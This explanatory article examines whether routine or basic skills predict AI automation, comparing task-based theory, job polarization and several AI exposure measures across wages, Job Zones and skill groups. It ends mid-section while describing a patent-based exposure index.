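# Do basic and advanced skills predict which work AI will automate?

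## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of the work in many jobs, and people usually predict which jobs will shrink by the skill they require. A common claim is that AI automates basic or routine work first and that advanced skills protect the workers who have them. On this view, a cashier is at more risk than an accountant, and an accountant is at more risk than a surgeon. Career advice to stay in school or "move up" assumes the same thing.

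The claim conflates how much education, training or ability work demands with whether anyone can write down the rules for doing it. Labor economists have treated these as separate properties for more than twenty years, and much of the evidence people cite about the first is actually about the second.

### Where the claim comes from

In the 1990s, economists noticed that firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. Many interpreted this as "skill-biased" technical change. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, complained that this interpretation "merely labels the correlation without explaining its cause", and asked what computers do.

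Their answer was that a computer carries out stored instructions, so it can take over a task only when a programmer can spell out every step. They called such tasks routine, and monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is an example. A nonroutine task is one whose rules people follow without being able to state them. Whether a task is routine does not depend on how hard people find it. Most adults can drive through city traffic and decipher the scrawl on a personal check without much thought, but both tasks counted as nonroutine in 2003.

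They then split each kind into manual work and work with information, and make a prediction for each of the four resulting categories. Computers should replace people in routine information work (record-keeping, calculation, the repetitive parts of a bank teller's job) and in routine manual work (sorting, repetitive assembly). They should make people more productive in nonroutine analytic and interactive work such as medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing. Computers should do little of either in nonroutine manual work (the examples given are janitorial services and truck driving).

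A short production model carries the argument from tasks to wages:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\,L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labor, $L_N$ is nonroutine labor, $C$ is computer capital, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. The equation adds routine labor and computer capital together, so a unit of one can replace a unit of the other. Employers will therefore pay no more for routine labor than for computing that does the same work, and the routine wage falls one for one with the price of computing. Nonroutine labor is a separate term, and it gains when computing gets cheaper because it has more routine input to work with. Each 1 percent fall in the price of computing raises the nonroutine wage relative to the routine wage by $1/\beta$ percent, or 2 percent if $\beta$ is one half, and some workers switch from routine to nonroutine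 tasks. Education enters only through a further assumption, that highly educated people have the advantage in nonroutine tasks.

To test the model, Autor and colleagues matched US government job descriptions to employment records from 1960 to 1998 and ranked each kind of work on a percentile scale fixed in 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average job fell 8.7 points in routine cognitive work and 4.3 points in routine manual work, and rose 6.8 points in analytic work and 11.5 points in interactive work. Industries with a larger share of routine tasks in 1960 took up computers faster. On average, an industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher placed about 19 points higher in the 1997 ranking of computer use, although routine share alone explained only a tenth of the variation between industries.

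The same study provides the best historical support for the idea that advanced skills protect workers. By its estimate, the shift in tasks explains 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998. But the people with the least schooling were not the ones whose work changed most. In its account, the task shifts were pervasive at all educational levels, yet the link between computers and the loss of routine cognitive work was strong among high school graduates and people with some college, and indistinguishable from zero among both high school dropouts and college graduates.

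Ranking jobs by wage shows a similar decline in the middle. In the 1980s US job growth rose steadily with pay, as the common claim would suggest. Autor, Katz and Kearney (2006) documented in *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* that in the 1990s jobs instead grew fastest at the top and the bottom, at the expense of middle-wage work. Siu and Jaimovich (2019) report in *Automation and the middle class* that from 1980 to 2005 the worst-paid occupations and those above roughly the 60th wage percentile gained employment share while the middle "hollowed out". Goos and Manning had found the same in Britain, and according to an essay on BBVA OpenMind they were the first to call it job polarization.

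One explanation from the 2003 framework is that middle-wage clerical, sales and production jobs followed codified procedures, while lower-paid cleaning and personal care jobs did not. If AI follows the precedent of the first wave of computers, it will mostly displace middle-wage work.

### How "routine" came to mean "basic"

In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, Autor (2013) describes a mistake of his own that shows how the two words can be confused. He and Michael Handel had tried to measure routine work in the 2003 sense by adding a question to a survey of US households, asking how much of the workday was spent on "short, repetitive tasks". Managers and professionals reported little of it, as expected, but workers in food service, cleaning and security reported about as much as clerical workers, and transportation workers reported substantially more.

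The respondents had answered sensibly. Mopping floors is repetitive for the janitor who does it every night, but it is a hard vision and movement problem for an engineer because no two floors present the same obstacles. Autor called the survey question naive and concluded that what is routine for a worker is generally not routine for a machine, and vice versa. In everyday English, though, "routine" has the janitor's meaning, so people take "computers replace routine tasks" to mean "machines replace dull, low-paid jobs", which the 2003 study neither argued nor found.

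A second shift in the meaning of "routine" is more recent. Programs that learn from examples do not need a programmer to state the rules, and they can now read handwriting, which once marked the limit of what computers could do. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review by university researchers and staff of the International Labour Organization (ILO, the United Nations agency for work), concludes that the routine/nonroutine distinction no longer suffices for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It describes nonroutine cognitive tasks that machines have begun to do as having "become" routine. But if "routine" means whatever machines can do, then "AI automates routine work" is true by definition and cannot help predict which work AI will automate. The word stays useful only if it keeps its older meaning, in which a routine task is one that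 a person or machine can do by following explicit rules, at whatever level of skill.

### Occupations, tasks and exposure

An occupation is a named bundle of tasks, such as cashier or radiologist. A task is a single piece of work within it, such as scanning an item or interpreting an MRI scan. Autor defines a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. The distinction matters because the match between skills and tasks can change. A lawyer who photocopies a contract has advanced skills but is doing a basic task, and if a machine takes over the copying, the lawyer's skills stay the same. Earlier researchers could not detect such changes because they used the average schooling of an occupation's workers as a proxy for the occupation's demands, as Autor and Price (2013) point out in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*.

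Most research on AI and jobs takes its tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which lists what people in each occupation do and rates the skills and abilities they need. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, count 18,796 task statements in the February 2026 release. The lists have known weaknesses. Each occupation has a single list, so the data don't distinguish a receptionist in a village medical practice from one in a teaching hospital. The lists also describe American jobs as they are now, which makes it harder to use them to judge a technology that may reorganize those jobs, or to study jobs in other countries.

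Exposure is the degree to which AI could perform or assist with the tasks of a job, by some stated method. Performing and assisting are different things. In automation the AI does the task in a person's place, while in augmentation it helps a person who still does it, and a score may count one or both. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Take a medical receptionist with five tasks and invented ratings:

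| Task | Importance (1 to 5) | Exposed to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Book appointments | 5 | Yes |
| Update patient records | 4 | Yes |
| Calm and direct patients at the desk | 5 | No |
| Carry samples to the laboratory | 3 | No |
| Restock the waiting room | 3 | No |

Two of the five tasks are exposed, so counting tasks gives an exposure of 40 percent. Researchers more often weight each task by its importance to the job. The weights here add up to 20 and the exposed tasks account for 9, which raises the score to 45 percent. If a person must still check every record the AI updates, the scorer might treat that task as only half exposed, and the score would drop to 7 out of 20, or 35 percent. The job and the software are the same in all three cases. None of these scores measures time. If appointments and records fill most of the receptionist's day, the exposed share of working hours is higher than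 45 percent.

Automation risk, unlike exposure, is the chance that workers in a job lose work or pay because machines take over its tasks. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) states that exposure indicators show "technological susceptibility, not labour market outcomes". For exposure to lead to automation, the machine must be cheaper than the worker, which depends on the worker's wage as much as on the machine. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used robots heavily to build cars in Japan but far less in India, where the robots were just as capable but labor cost about a tenth as much. An employer must then reorganize the work around the machine. The effect on jobs also depends on how customers respond to the lower cost, since they may buy so much more that the firm needs as many people as before. A clinic whose receptionists are 45 percent exposed might let some of them go, keep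 them all and see more patients, or never buy the software.

### Four yardsticks of skill level

Calling a skill "basic" or "advanced" requires a scale, and researchers use at least four. The scales often agree on jobs at the extremes, but they can rank the same job quite differently when it falls in between.

Wages are the easiest measure of difficulty to look up, but they also reflect how scarce a kind of worker is, and they change for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Autor describes a case in which better-trained workers take over a task from less-trained ones. Pay for the task rises, while the people who used to do it earn less.

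Schooling has a different flaw as a measure of skill, because automation can change it. In US clerical and production occupations, the share of college-educated workers rose while employment fell. Autor suggests that the remaining tasks were the nonroutine ones, in which educated workers have an advantage. An occupation's average schooling can therefore rise because machines have taken over its simpler tasks. Someone who looked at the occupation only after this change would see it as advanced and might conclude that it had always been safe from automation.

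Job Zones combine education, experience and on-the-job training in one grade. O*NET's *Job Zones* sets out the five-step version, which puts dishwashers and baristas in Zone 1, bank tellers in Zone 2, electricians in Zone 3, graphic designers in Zone 4, and lawyers, pharmacists and clergy in Zone 5. Clergy earn far less than lawyers, so they rank lower by wage than by Job Zone. Electricians rank well below graphic designers by years of college, since most graphic designers need a four-year degree. But an electrician needs three or four years of apprenticeship, or several years of vocational training, and often a license, so the gap nearly closes if all training counts equally.

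The grades also change over time. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the database adopted a four-level scheme in February 2026 and updated the assignments of 325 occupations, so a Zone number in an older study does not carry over to a newer one. Such changes can also affect visa filings. The law firm note Greenberg Traurig's *DOL Raises the Bar for Computer Systems Analysts* advises employers on the effects of moving computer systems analysts from Zone 3 to Zone 4.

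Rated difficulty is measured separately for each ability, with analysts or workers scoring how much of it a job requires. On the scale for coordinating eye, hand and foot that Autor and colleagues took from the government's older job descriptions, piloting a passenger plane and pruning shade trees are examples of the same level, and a gymnast ranks above both. This ranking is reasonable for coordination but would be absurd for skill in general. Some scales are hard to make sense of even as measures of a single ability. On the scale for "systems evaluation", the example for level 4 is working out why a client is unhappy, and the example for level 6 is evaluating the performance of a computer system. Autor cites a National Research Council report that found no clear reason why the second should require more of the ability than the first.

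### Routine and basic are separate questions

The table below combines skill level with the 2003 distinction. Its rows group tasks by skill level, measured by schooling and training, and its columns group them only by whether explicit rules are enough to do them.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Scanning items at a checkout | Cooking to order |
| More advanced | Standard bookkeeping or tax calculation | Negotiation |

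If routine and basic meant the same thing, two of the four cells would be empty. Not every placement is secure, however.

Cooking's placement in the table is the least certain. The handbook behind the older job ratings lists mixing and baking ingredients according to recipes as an example of finger dexterity, which Autor and colleagues used as their measure of routine manual work. A decade later, Autor put food service workers in the non-routine column with truck drivers, because both have to see and adapt to changing surroundings. Both classifications can be right, because kitchens differ. A bakery line has one recipe, measured ingredients and a fixed oven, so it needs much less flexibility. A restaurant cook handles several orders at once and has to change dishes when customers ask. Cooking's row is also debatable, since some cooks train for years and others learn on the job in weeks.

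Bookkeeping has the opposite problem, because part of it is nonroutine. Recording and calculating are textbook routine tasks, but the same handbook classifies setting up and running a general accounting system as planning and direction, which counts as nonroutine. Bookkeeping is also only modestly "more advanced", since many people do it without a degree. Calculating latitude and longitude with standard navigation aids, also from the handbook, is a clearer example of trained but routine work, because few people can do it untaught and every step follows a rule.

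Negotiation is clearly nonroutine. Whether it is advanced depends on who is negotiating, since a merger lawyer has spent years in graduate school while a market trader may have left school at sixteen. Scanning is the easiest to classify, as long as the entry refers only to the scan itself. The rest of a cashier's job, which includes dealing with loose produce, torn labels and impatient customers, would not fit in the same cell.

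### The argument in four premises

To get from "AI is good at basic work" to "people in basic jobs will lose them", the common claim needs four steps.

1. Work can be ranked on one scale of skill.
2. AI masters the lower levels of that scale before the higher ones.
3. The tasks of a job share the job's level.
4. What AI can do predicts which jobs disappear.

The example of a bank teller shows how the four premises fit together. The teller's job is low on the scale (premise 1), and machines handle low-level work first (premise 2). All of a teller's tasks are at that level (premise 3), so machines should be able to do them all and replace the tellers (premise 4). In practice, cash machines took over many of the teller's functions, but Autor and colleagues remark that they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, tellers moved from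 handling cash to customer service.

Premise 1 can hold while premise 2 fails, as in the model that Acemoglu and Autor proposed in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* and that Autor summarizes. The model ranks all tasks from least to most complex. Low-skilled workers do the simplest tasks, medium-skilled workers do the middle ones, and high-skilled workers do the most complex, so there is a single scale of skill, as premise 1 requires. Machines then become cheaper than people at some of the middle tasks. The displaced workers move to both simpler and more complex tasks, where they compete with the people already doing them. If they are nearly as good as low-skilled workers at the simpler tasks, most of them move down, and low-skilled wages can fall even though machines have not taken over any low-skilled work. The model also counts against premise 4, since the people who lose pay need not be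 the ones whose tasks were automated.

A more careful version of premise 2 would replace schooling and wages with the features that make a task hard for AI. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues propose four: how much knowledge a task requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context it needs. They call a task complex when it scores high on at least three. A standard tax calculation would probably count as simple, because it requires knowledge but has a clear goal and can be done largely on its own. This test may well be a better guide to what AI can do, but it doesn't rank workers by education, so it can't support the advice that education protects them.

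People state premise 3 least often. Autor argues that many middle-skill jobs, such as radiology technician and nurse technician, mix tasks from across the skill range. The mix also changes over time. In the 2003 estimates, changes within occupations that kept the same name accounted for almost half of the effect on demand for graduates. In German surveys, most of the change in the country's task structure between 1979 and 1999 happened within detailed occupations rather than through shifts of workers between them. A label such as "basic job" leaves out both the variety of tasks within a job and the way those tasks change.

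The dispute over premise 4 is about whether the tasks in a job can be split up. Autor expects many jobs to survive because splitting them ruins the service. His example is a support technician who can only read out what is on the screen and so can't solve the caller's problem. Gupta and Kumar expect the opposite from AI agents, systems that take a goal and carry out all the steps themselves. In their hypothetical case, an agent closes a firm's monthly books at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one reviewer catches the errors of fifty such agents. The firm then has little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the remaining 20 percent of the work. A job could have the same exposure score in both cases, so deciding between them requires records of what employers did.

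## How exposure scores vary between skill levels

Exposure scores can help test premise 2, that AI masters basic work before advanced work, though they can't settle the dispute over whether jobs can be split up. If the premise is right, occupations that rank low on a measure of skill should have the highest exposure scores. Researchers have scored most US occupations many times, and whether low-skill jobs score highest depends on whose scores one uses. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team built its measure.

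### Five measures from before 2025

Frey and Osborne (2017) estimated the probability that computers could take over a whole occupation. Machine-learning experts read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled each occupation automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then chose nine O*NET ratings as "bottlenecks", meaning job demands that would be hard to automate. Four were social (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others), two were creative (originality and the arts), and three were physical (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in awkward positions). They fitted a statistical model relating the nine ratings to the 70 labels and used it to estimate a probability for each of the 702 occupations in their data. The probabilities ranged from 0.003 to 0.99, and those for telemarketers, tax preparers and insurance underwriters were among the highest.

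A job that needed little persuasion, originality or dexterity was likely to score high on this method, whatever else it required. Pricing insurance risks takes training, for example, but none of the nine ratings measures it. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also note that the model's accuracy is unclear, and that it gave cooks and waiters a surprisingly high chance of automation.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) asked which work activities suit machine learning, the kind of AI that learns from examples. Online workers scored 2,069 activities against a rubric of 23 equally weighted items, such as whether a machine can read the output, whether enough data exist and how much is at stake. High stakes lowered the score, so an activity could score low because mistakes would be serious, even if a machine rarely made any. On a scale from 1 to 5, every occupation scored between 2.83 and 3.91,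 and most were within about a tenth of a point of the average. Small differences in score therefore determine the ranking, which has mechanical drafters and concierges near the top.

Webb (2020) used patents instead of opinions to measure exposure. He searched for patents containing terms such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles (like "diagnose" and "disease"), and measured how often similar pairs appear in an occupation's O*NET tasks. Inventors can patent a machine more easily than a new use for a chatbot, which probably explains why wastewater plant operators, marine engineers and physicists rank high.

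Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) rated abilities instead of tasks. They listed ten fast-improving applications of AI, including translation, image recognition and strategy games, and asked 2,000 online respondents whether these could be used for each of 52 human abilities, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on abilities that respondents linked to AI. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries score highest. The score doesn't separate jobs that AI could take over from jobs it could help with.

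Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock (2024) measured exposure to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Human raters and the model GPT-4 went through 19,265 tasks and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. For some tasks the model alone would be enough, and for others it would need extra software around it. The preferred score counts the second kind at half weight:

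$$\beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2$$

Here $E_1$ is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model alone could speed up this much, and $E_2$ is the share that would also need extra software. If an occupation has ten tasks, with three of the first kind and four of the second, its score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Leaving out the tasks that need extra software would give 0.3, and counting them in full would give 0.7. GPT-4 also rated how much of each task a language model could complete by itself. These ratings gave each occupation a separate automation score, which averaged 0.32 across occupations.

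These five measures reflect what the people who built them expected of AI at the time, and even the latest is based on the language models of 2023.

### Measures built from what people use AI for

Newer measures start from actual use. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced one called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible and it turned up often enough in work-related use of Claude. It scores 1 if people always hand it over to Claude entirely, 0.5 if they only get help with it, and 0.75 if they do each half of the time. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

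Computer programmers have the highest exposure score, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics. Programmers and data entry keyers score within 8 points of each other despite large differences in schooling and pay, while data entry keyers and dishwashers, whose jobs are both basic by those measures, score 67 points apart.

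AI may be able to do work that scores zero. Anthropic had not observed Claude authorizing drug refills, for instance, although a language model could plausibly speed that up. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered 33 percent. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can keep people from using AI for work it could speed up. The scores also reflect who Claude's customers are, and many of them write code.

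Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, tried to depend less on one company's customers by combining 1.9 million Claude queries from a week in August 2025 with published figures on how people used ChatGPT at work. They converted use into exposure by assumption, treating the most heavily used tasks as 80 percent doable by AI and lower bands as 70, 60 and 50 percent doable. About 85 percent of tasks had no Claude queries, and they assigned these 5 percent because even a tree trimmer might get a useful tip. For 223 tasks that people used Claude mainly to help with, such as teaching and counseling, they cut the figure to 40 percent. Other researchers could reasonably have picked other numbers, so the ranking of occupations deserves more trust than the percentages.

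### How the slope changed direction

Steele and Cruz also compared their measure with the five older ones on the same occupations. They measured skill level by median salary in 2022 and by a score for how complex the work is.

The complexity score comes from O*NET's list of 41 general work activities, such as getting information, making decisions or repairing mechanical equipment. For each occupation, O*NET rates how important each activity is, from 1 to 5, and at what level of difficulty people perform it, from 0 to 7. Steele and Cruz rescaled the level to run from 0 to 100 and averaged it over the activities, giving more weight to the important ones:

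$$\text{Complexity} = \sum_{k=1}^{41} w_k \cdot \frac{100\,L_k}{7}$$

$L_k$ is the level of activity $k$, and $w_k$ is its share of the job's total importance, so the weights add up to 1. For example, a job might have two activities, one at level 6 with 70 percent of the importance and one at level 2 with 30 percent. On a 100-point scale, the levels become 85.7 and 28.6, and the job's complexity is 0.7 × 85.7 + 0.3 × 28.6, or about 69. Real occupations range from 18.6 to 74.5, with an average of 52. The score has the advantage of describing the work itself rather than workers' pay or diplomas, but it relies on O*NET's level scales, which are sometimes puzzling.

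On Frey and Osborne's measure, exposure falls steeply as salaries rise, and it also falls with complexity. On the 2018 machine-learning rubric, exposure is unrelated to salary and declines slightly with complexity. On the other four measures, exposure rises with both, modestly on Webb's patent-based measure and most steeply on Felten and colleagues' ability-based measure. The slopes are slightly steeper for complexity than for salary. The direction differs between measures for complexity as well as salary, so the difference does not come only from using pay to represent skill.

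The differences between measures seem to depend as much on what researchers chose to rate as on when they rated it. Part of the difference does come from a change in AI itself. The experts of 2017 assumed that most creative, social and nonroutine information work would stay out of reach, and the ILO brief concludes in retrospect that they underestimated generative AI. But Felten and colleagues published their measure in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it has the steepest upward slope of all because they rated abilities such as oral comprehension, which lawyers and teachers rely on heavily.

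Defenders of the common claim could object that the newer measures count AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them. If AI assists lawyers and replaces clerks, a combined score could rise with skill even though the clerks face all of the automation. Steele and Cruz's comparison partly answers this objection. From Eloundou and colleagues' measures, it uses the automation score, which covers only what a language model could do by itself, and that score still rises with salary and complexity. But the score is GPT-4's estimate of what language models can do, not a record of automation.

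The usage data give the objection some support. Steele and Cruz ranked occupations by how much people used Claude as a helper and, separately, by how much they delegated to it. At the same rank of heavy use, occupations where people mostly wanted help paid up to $7,000 a year more than those where they mostly delegated. The gap is modest, and the queries included personal as well as work use, but the result fits the idea that people delegate less of the best-paid work, even when they use AI for it a lot.

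del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that on both Webb's and Eloundou and colleagues' measures, exposure rises with pay but falls slightly in the very best-paid occupations. When Steele and Cruz averaged five measures, leaving out Frey and Osborne's, exposure was highest in Job Zone 4, where most jobs call for a bachelor's degree. Doctors and chief executives scored near the middle. Zone 3, which includes plumbers, carpenters and dental hygienists, had the largest share of occupations with above-median pay and below-median exposure. By these scores, someone who followed the advice to "move up" from a skilled trade to an office job that requires a degree would usually become more exposed. Office and administrative support is an exception to the rise in exposure with pay, since it has high exposure but below-median pay.

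### A clear slope can leave most of the variation unexplained

A slope shows how much exposure changes, on average, as skill level rises, but not how close individual occupations are to that average, and a person choosing a job needs to know both.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated the correlation between exposure and the logarithm of an occupation's median wage. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that all occupations lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that a straight line is no help at all. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in exposure that the line accounts for. Besides the five older measures, they included a set of ratings by Gmyrek and colleagues (2023), who had ChatGPT assess the tasks in an international list of occupations. They also included the AI Impact score (AII), the share of an occupation's tasks that closely match the text of an AI patent.

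| Measure | Correlation with log median wage | Variation explained by wage |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | 31% |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | −0.07 | 0.5% |
| AII | 0.18 | 3% |
| Webb | 0.27 | 7% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | 0.28 | 8% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 | 18% |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 | 29% |

Frey and Osborne's scores show the strongest correlation in the table, and they agree with the common claim that low-paid work is the most exposed. However, their measure is also based on the most dated assumptions about AI.

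On Eloundou and colleagues' measure, where the correlation is 0.42, an occupation whose log wage is one standard deviation above average scores, on average, 0.42 standard deviations higher on exposure. The slope is clear, but a straight-line fit to wages accounts for only 18 percent of the variation in exposure. If pay and exposure both follow bell curves, guessing that the better-paid of two randomly chosen occupations is more exposed would be right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The same guess would be right about 56 percent of the time with the AII and about 68 percent with Felten and colleagues' measure.

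All of the correlations in the table are statistically significant, meaning only that chance alone would rarely produce correlations so far from zero. With several hundred occupations, even a correlation as weak as the AII's is easily significant.

Real differences between jobs of the same skill level don't account for all of the unexplained variation, though. Some of it is error in the scores, and some may arise because a straight line doesn't fit the bend near the top well. Wage is also only a proxy for skill, so a better measure might explain more. Steele and Cruz's somewhat steeper slopes for complexity suggest this, but they show their results as graphs and don't report how much of the variation complexity explains.

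Broad occupational groups also leave out much of the variation in exposure. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sorted occupations into 22 major groups, the typical spread of Frey and Osborne's scores within a group was often nearly half the group's average. Scores on the 2018 rubric hardly differed between groups, and most of the variation was within them. The ILO brief draws on the same analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it adds that exposure varies more within lower-skilled groups such as office support and sales than within the highly exposed professional groups.

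### Skill groups in Britain

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) presents a British index that uses skill groups instead of pay. It draws on a national survey in which workers rated the importance of up to 44 activities in their own jobs. Nine AI models then judged, for each activity in each of 25 occupational groups, how likely it was that generative AI could save at least a quarter of the time. The researchers weighted these ratings by the importance each worker had reported, so two people with the same job title can get different scores. O*NET doesn't allow this because it has a single task list per occupation.

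They then ranked 5,784 workers from least to most exposed. Workers in the highest skill group (senior managers, professionals and technicians) were on average at the 69th percentile. The next group, which includes junior managers and clerical workers, was at the 65th. The group with skilled trades and personal services was at the 29th, and the one with machine operatives and elementary occupations was at the 14th.

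Exposure rises with skill "only coarsely", in Henseke and colleagues' words. Scores drop by 37 points between the upper two groups and the lower two, and the gap is at least 31 points for all nine AI models. The two upper groups differ by only 4 points, and the order is reversed for two of the nine models. The activities behind the scores suggest why. Reading and writing long documents were among the most exposed, while physical strength and stamina were the bottom two for every model. The large gap is roughly the one between desk work and physical work. If a job is mostly reading and writing, knowing whether a professional or a clerk does it adds little to a prediction of its exposure.

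Exposure scores also rise with education. Graduates scored 25 percentile points higher than workers whose highest qualification was from secondary school, and workers with less than a secondary qualification scored 12 points lower than that middle group. But when Henseke and colleagues compared workers within the same detailed occupation, the graduates' lead shrank to 2.7 points. Education is associated with exposure mainly because it leads people into different occupations.

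The nine models ranked the activities in similar orders, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but their estimates of the amount of exposure differed widely. Given the same instructions and the same jobs, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was less than 0.1 percent with one model and 38 percent with another. When the researchers raised the cutoff for time saved from a quarter to half for one model, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29 percent to 4 percent, while the order of workers barely changed. Claims that one group is more exposed than another are therefore more reliable than claims that some percentage of jobs is "highly exposed", which depend heavily on the model and the cutoff.

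About a quarter of the variation in a single model's ratings came from the model rather than the work. If the same share of the variation in Eloundou and colleagues' scores were error, wages would explain roughly 24 percent of the remaining variation, up from 18 percent of the total, and most of the variation would still be unexplained.

Comparing the nine models can't reveal a mistake they all share. They learned from much of the same text, including articles about which jobs AI will affect, so they may be repeating common opinion. The 44 activities also account for only about a third of working hours. Henseke and colleagues therefore compared the index with people's reports of using AI at work. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, the estimated share of workers using AI rose from 31 to 47 percent in the most exposed fifth and stayed below 10 percent in the least exposed fifth.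 The index also agrees about equally well with the human and the GPT-4 versions of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, so the agreement isn't simply due to similarities between AI models.

Frey and Osborne's probabilities do badly by comparison. They have a correlation of −0.58 with the British index, and adding them and four other measures of older technologies barely improved the prediction of who used AI. The newer measures are therefore the better guide for generative AI, and they give higher exposure scores to more advanced work. But AI use does not establish replacement, since a professional who reports using AI may have lost no tasks to it.

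### A shared category for web developers and call centers

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure relative to one another. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the bureau combined five existing sources. Three compare AI's capabilities with the tasks or abilities a job involves, and two record what people used Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for.

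The top exposure category includes jobs at different skill levels. Its 206 occupations include web developers, who often need a degree, and customer service representatives, who usually don't. Combining sources makes the result less dependent on any one team's assumptions, but it can't remove an error the sources share. The categories also don't separate automation from augmentation, and the bureau warns against reading them as forecasts of job loss.

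### What the label "basic skills" hides

A job's exposure score combines skills that may relate to AI in different ways, so ranking whole occupations hides differences between skills. O*NET's terms also make these differences easy to miss. It groups writing, science and critical thinking under "basic skills", where "basic" means that they help people learn other things, not that they are easy or belong to low-paid work.

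Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, summarizing the findings of Eloundou and colleagues, report that occupations that depend on writing and programming are highly exposed to language models, while those that depend on scientific and analytical skills, including critical thinking, are less exposed. O*NET classes writing, science and critical thinking as basic skills, and programming as a technical skill. Whether a skill is basic therefore does not reliably predict exposure, at least as raters judged language models in 2023.

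An older Pew Research Center analysis, *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, appears to contradict this. It grouped O*NET's 35 skills into five families and found that analytical skills, including science, matter more in highly exposed jobs. But the analytical family also contains mathematics and programming, so a strong link between programming and exposure could make the whole family look linked to exposure. Critical thinking is in a different family with writing, reading and speaking, and 59 percent of workers in the most exposed jobs were in occupations where that family matters most. Both findings could be true, because a job that needs a lot of science usually also needs a lot of reading, writing and computing, and it can be more exposed than average even if the scientific work is its least exposed part.

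Pew's clearest result is that only 2 percent of workers in the most exposed jobs were in occupations where mechanical skills, such as repairing and installing, matter most. Elevator installers need these skills at a high level and do mostly low-exposure work. This pattern fits the British divide between document work and physical work better than it fits any ranking by difficulty.

Investors seem to divide advanced work in another way. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how companies' share prices moved with growth in paid AI use, then used those movements to score the occupations that the companies employ. Scores were more positive for occupations with more nonroutine interactive work, such as persuading and instructing, and more negative for those with more nonroutine analytic work. The two effects are about equally large,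 although both kinds of work are advanced in the 2003 framework. The scores reflect which firms investors expect to gain from AI, not which tasks AI can do, and existing exposure measures explain less than 2 percent of their variation. A positive score could mean that AI makes the workers more valuable or that it lets their employer do without them.

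## A patent study that finds variation within skill levels

A score for a whole occupation gives a radiologist one number for two different tasks, reading a scan and explaining it to a patient. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*, scored each task separately. They compared the text of 17,879 O*NET task descriptions with 24,758 US patents on AI from 2015 to 2022, and concluded that AI's impact does not follow the division between routine and nonroutine work. Their score, the AII, has a correlation with pay of only 0.18.

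An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2023), argued that the difference between basic and advanced skills does not explain which work AI affects. It gave the examples that AI may affect scanning items but not cooking, and image analysis in radiology but not interpersonal skills. The 2024 version used scanning items as an example of a routine task and contrasted it with an air traffic controller's decisions under stress. Neither version rates individual tasks for difficulty or routineness, so the study can't test either claim directly. It can show whether jobs with similar training get similar scores, and whether tasks within the same job do.

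### From patent text to a score

Septiandri and colleagues wanted a finer comparison than the older measures allow. A measure based on abilities doesn't distinguish designing a database from alphabetizing library files, because both need "information ordering". A measure that matches words doesn't separate a data bank from a bank that lends money.

The study used a language model called Sentence-T5, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings should get similar lists even if they share few words. To compare two passages, one treats their lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

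For each task, the method computes this similarity with the title and abstract of every patent and keeps the highest value:

$$\alpha_t = \max_p\ \text{sim}(v_t, v_p)$$

Here $v_t$ is the embedding of task $t$ and $v_p$ is the embedding of patent $p$. The maximum works better than the average because most patents are unrelated to any given task. For example, if a task has similarities of 0.86, 0.70 and 0.69 with three patents, the average of 0.75 would obscure the close match with the first patent.

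The method then ranks all tasks by $\alpha_t$ and counts those above the 90th percentile as affected by AI. An occupation's AII is the affected share of its tasks:

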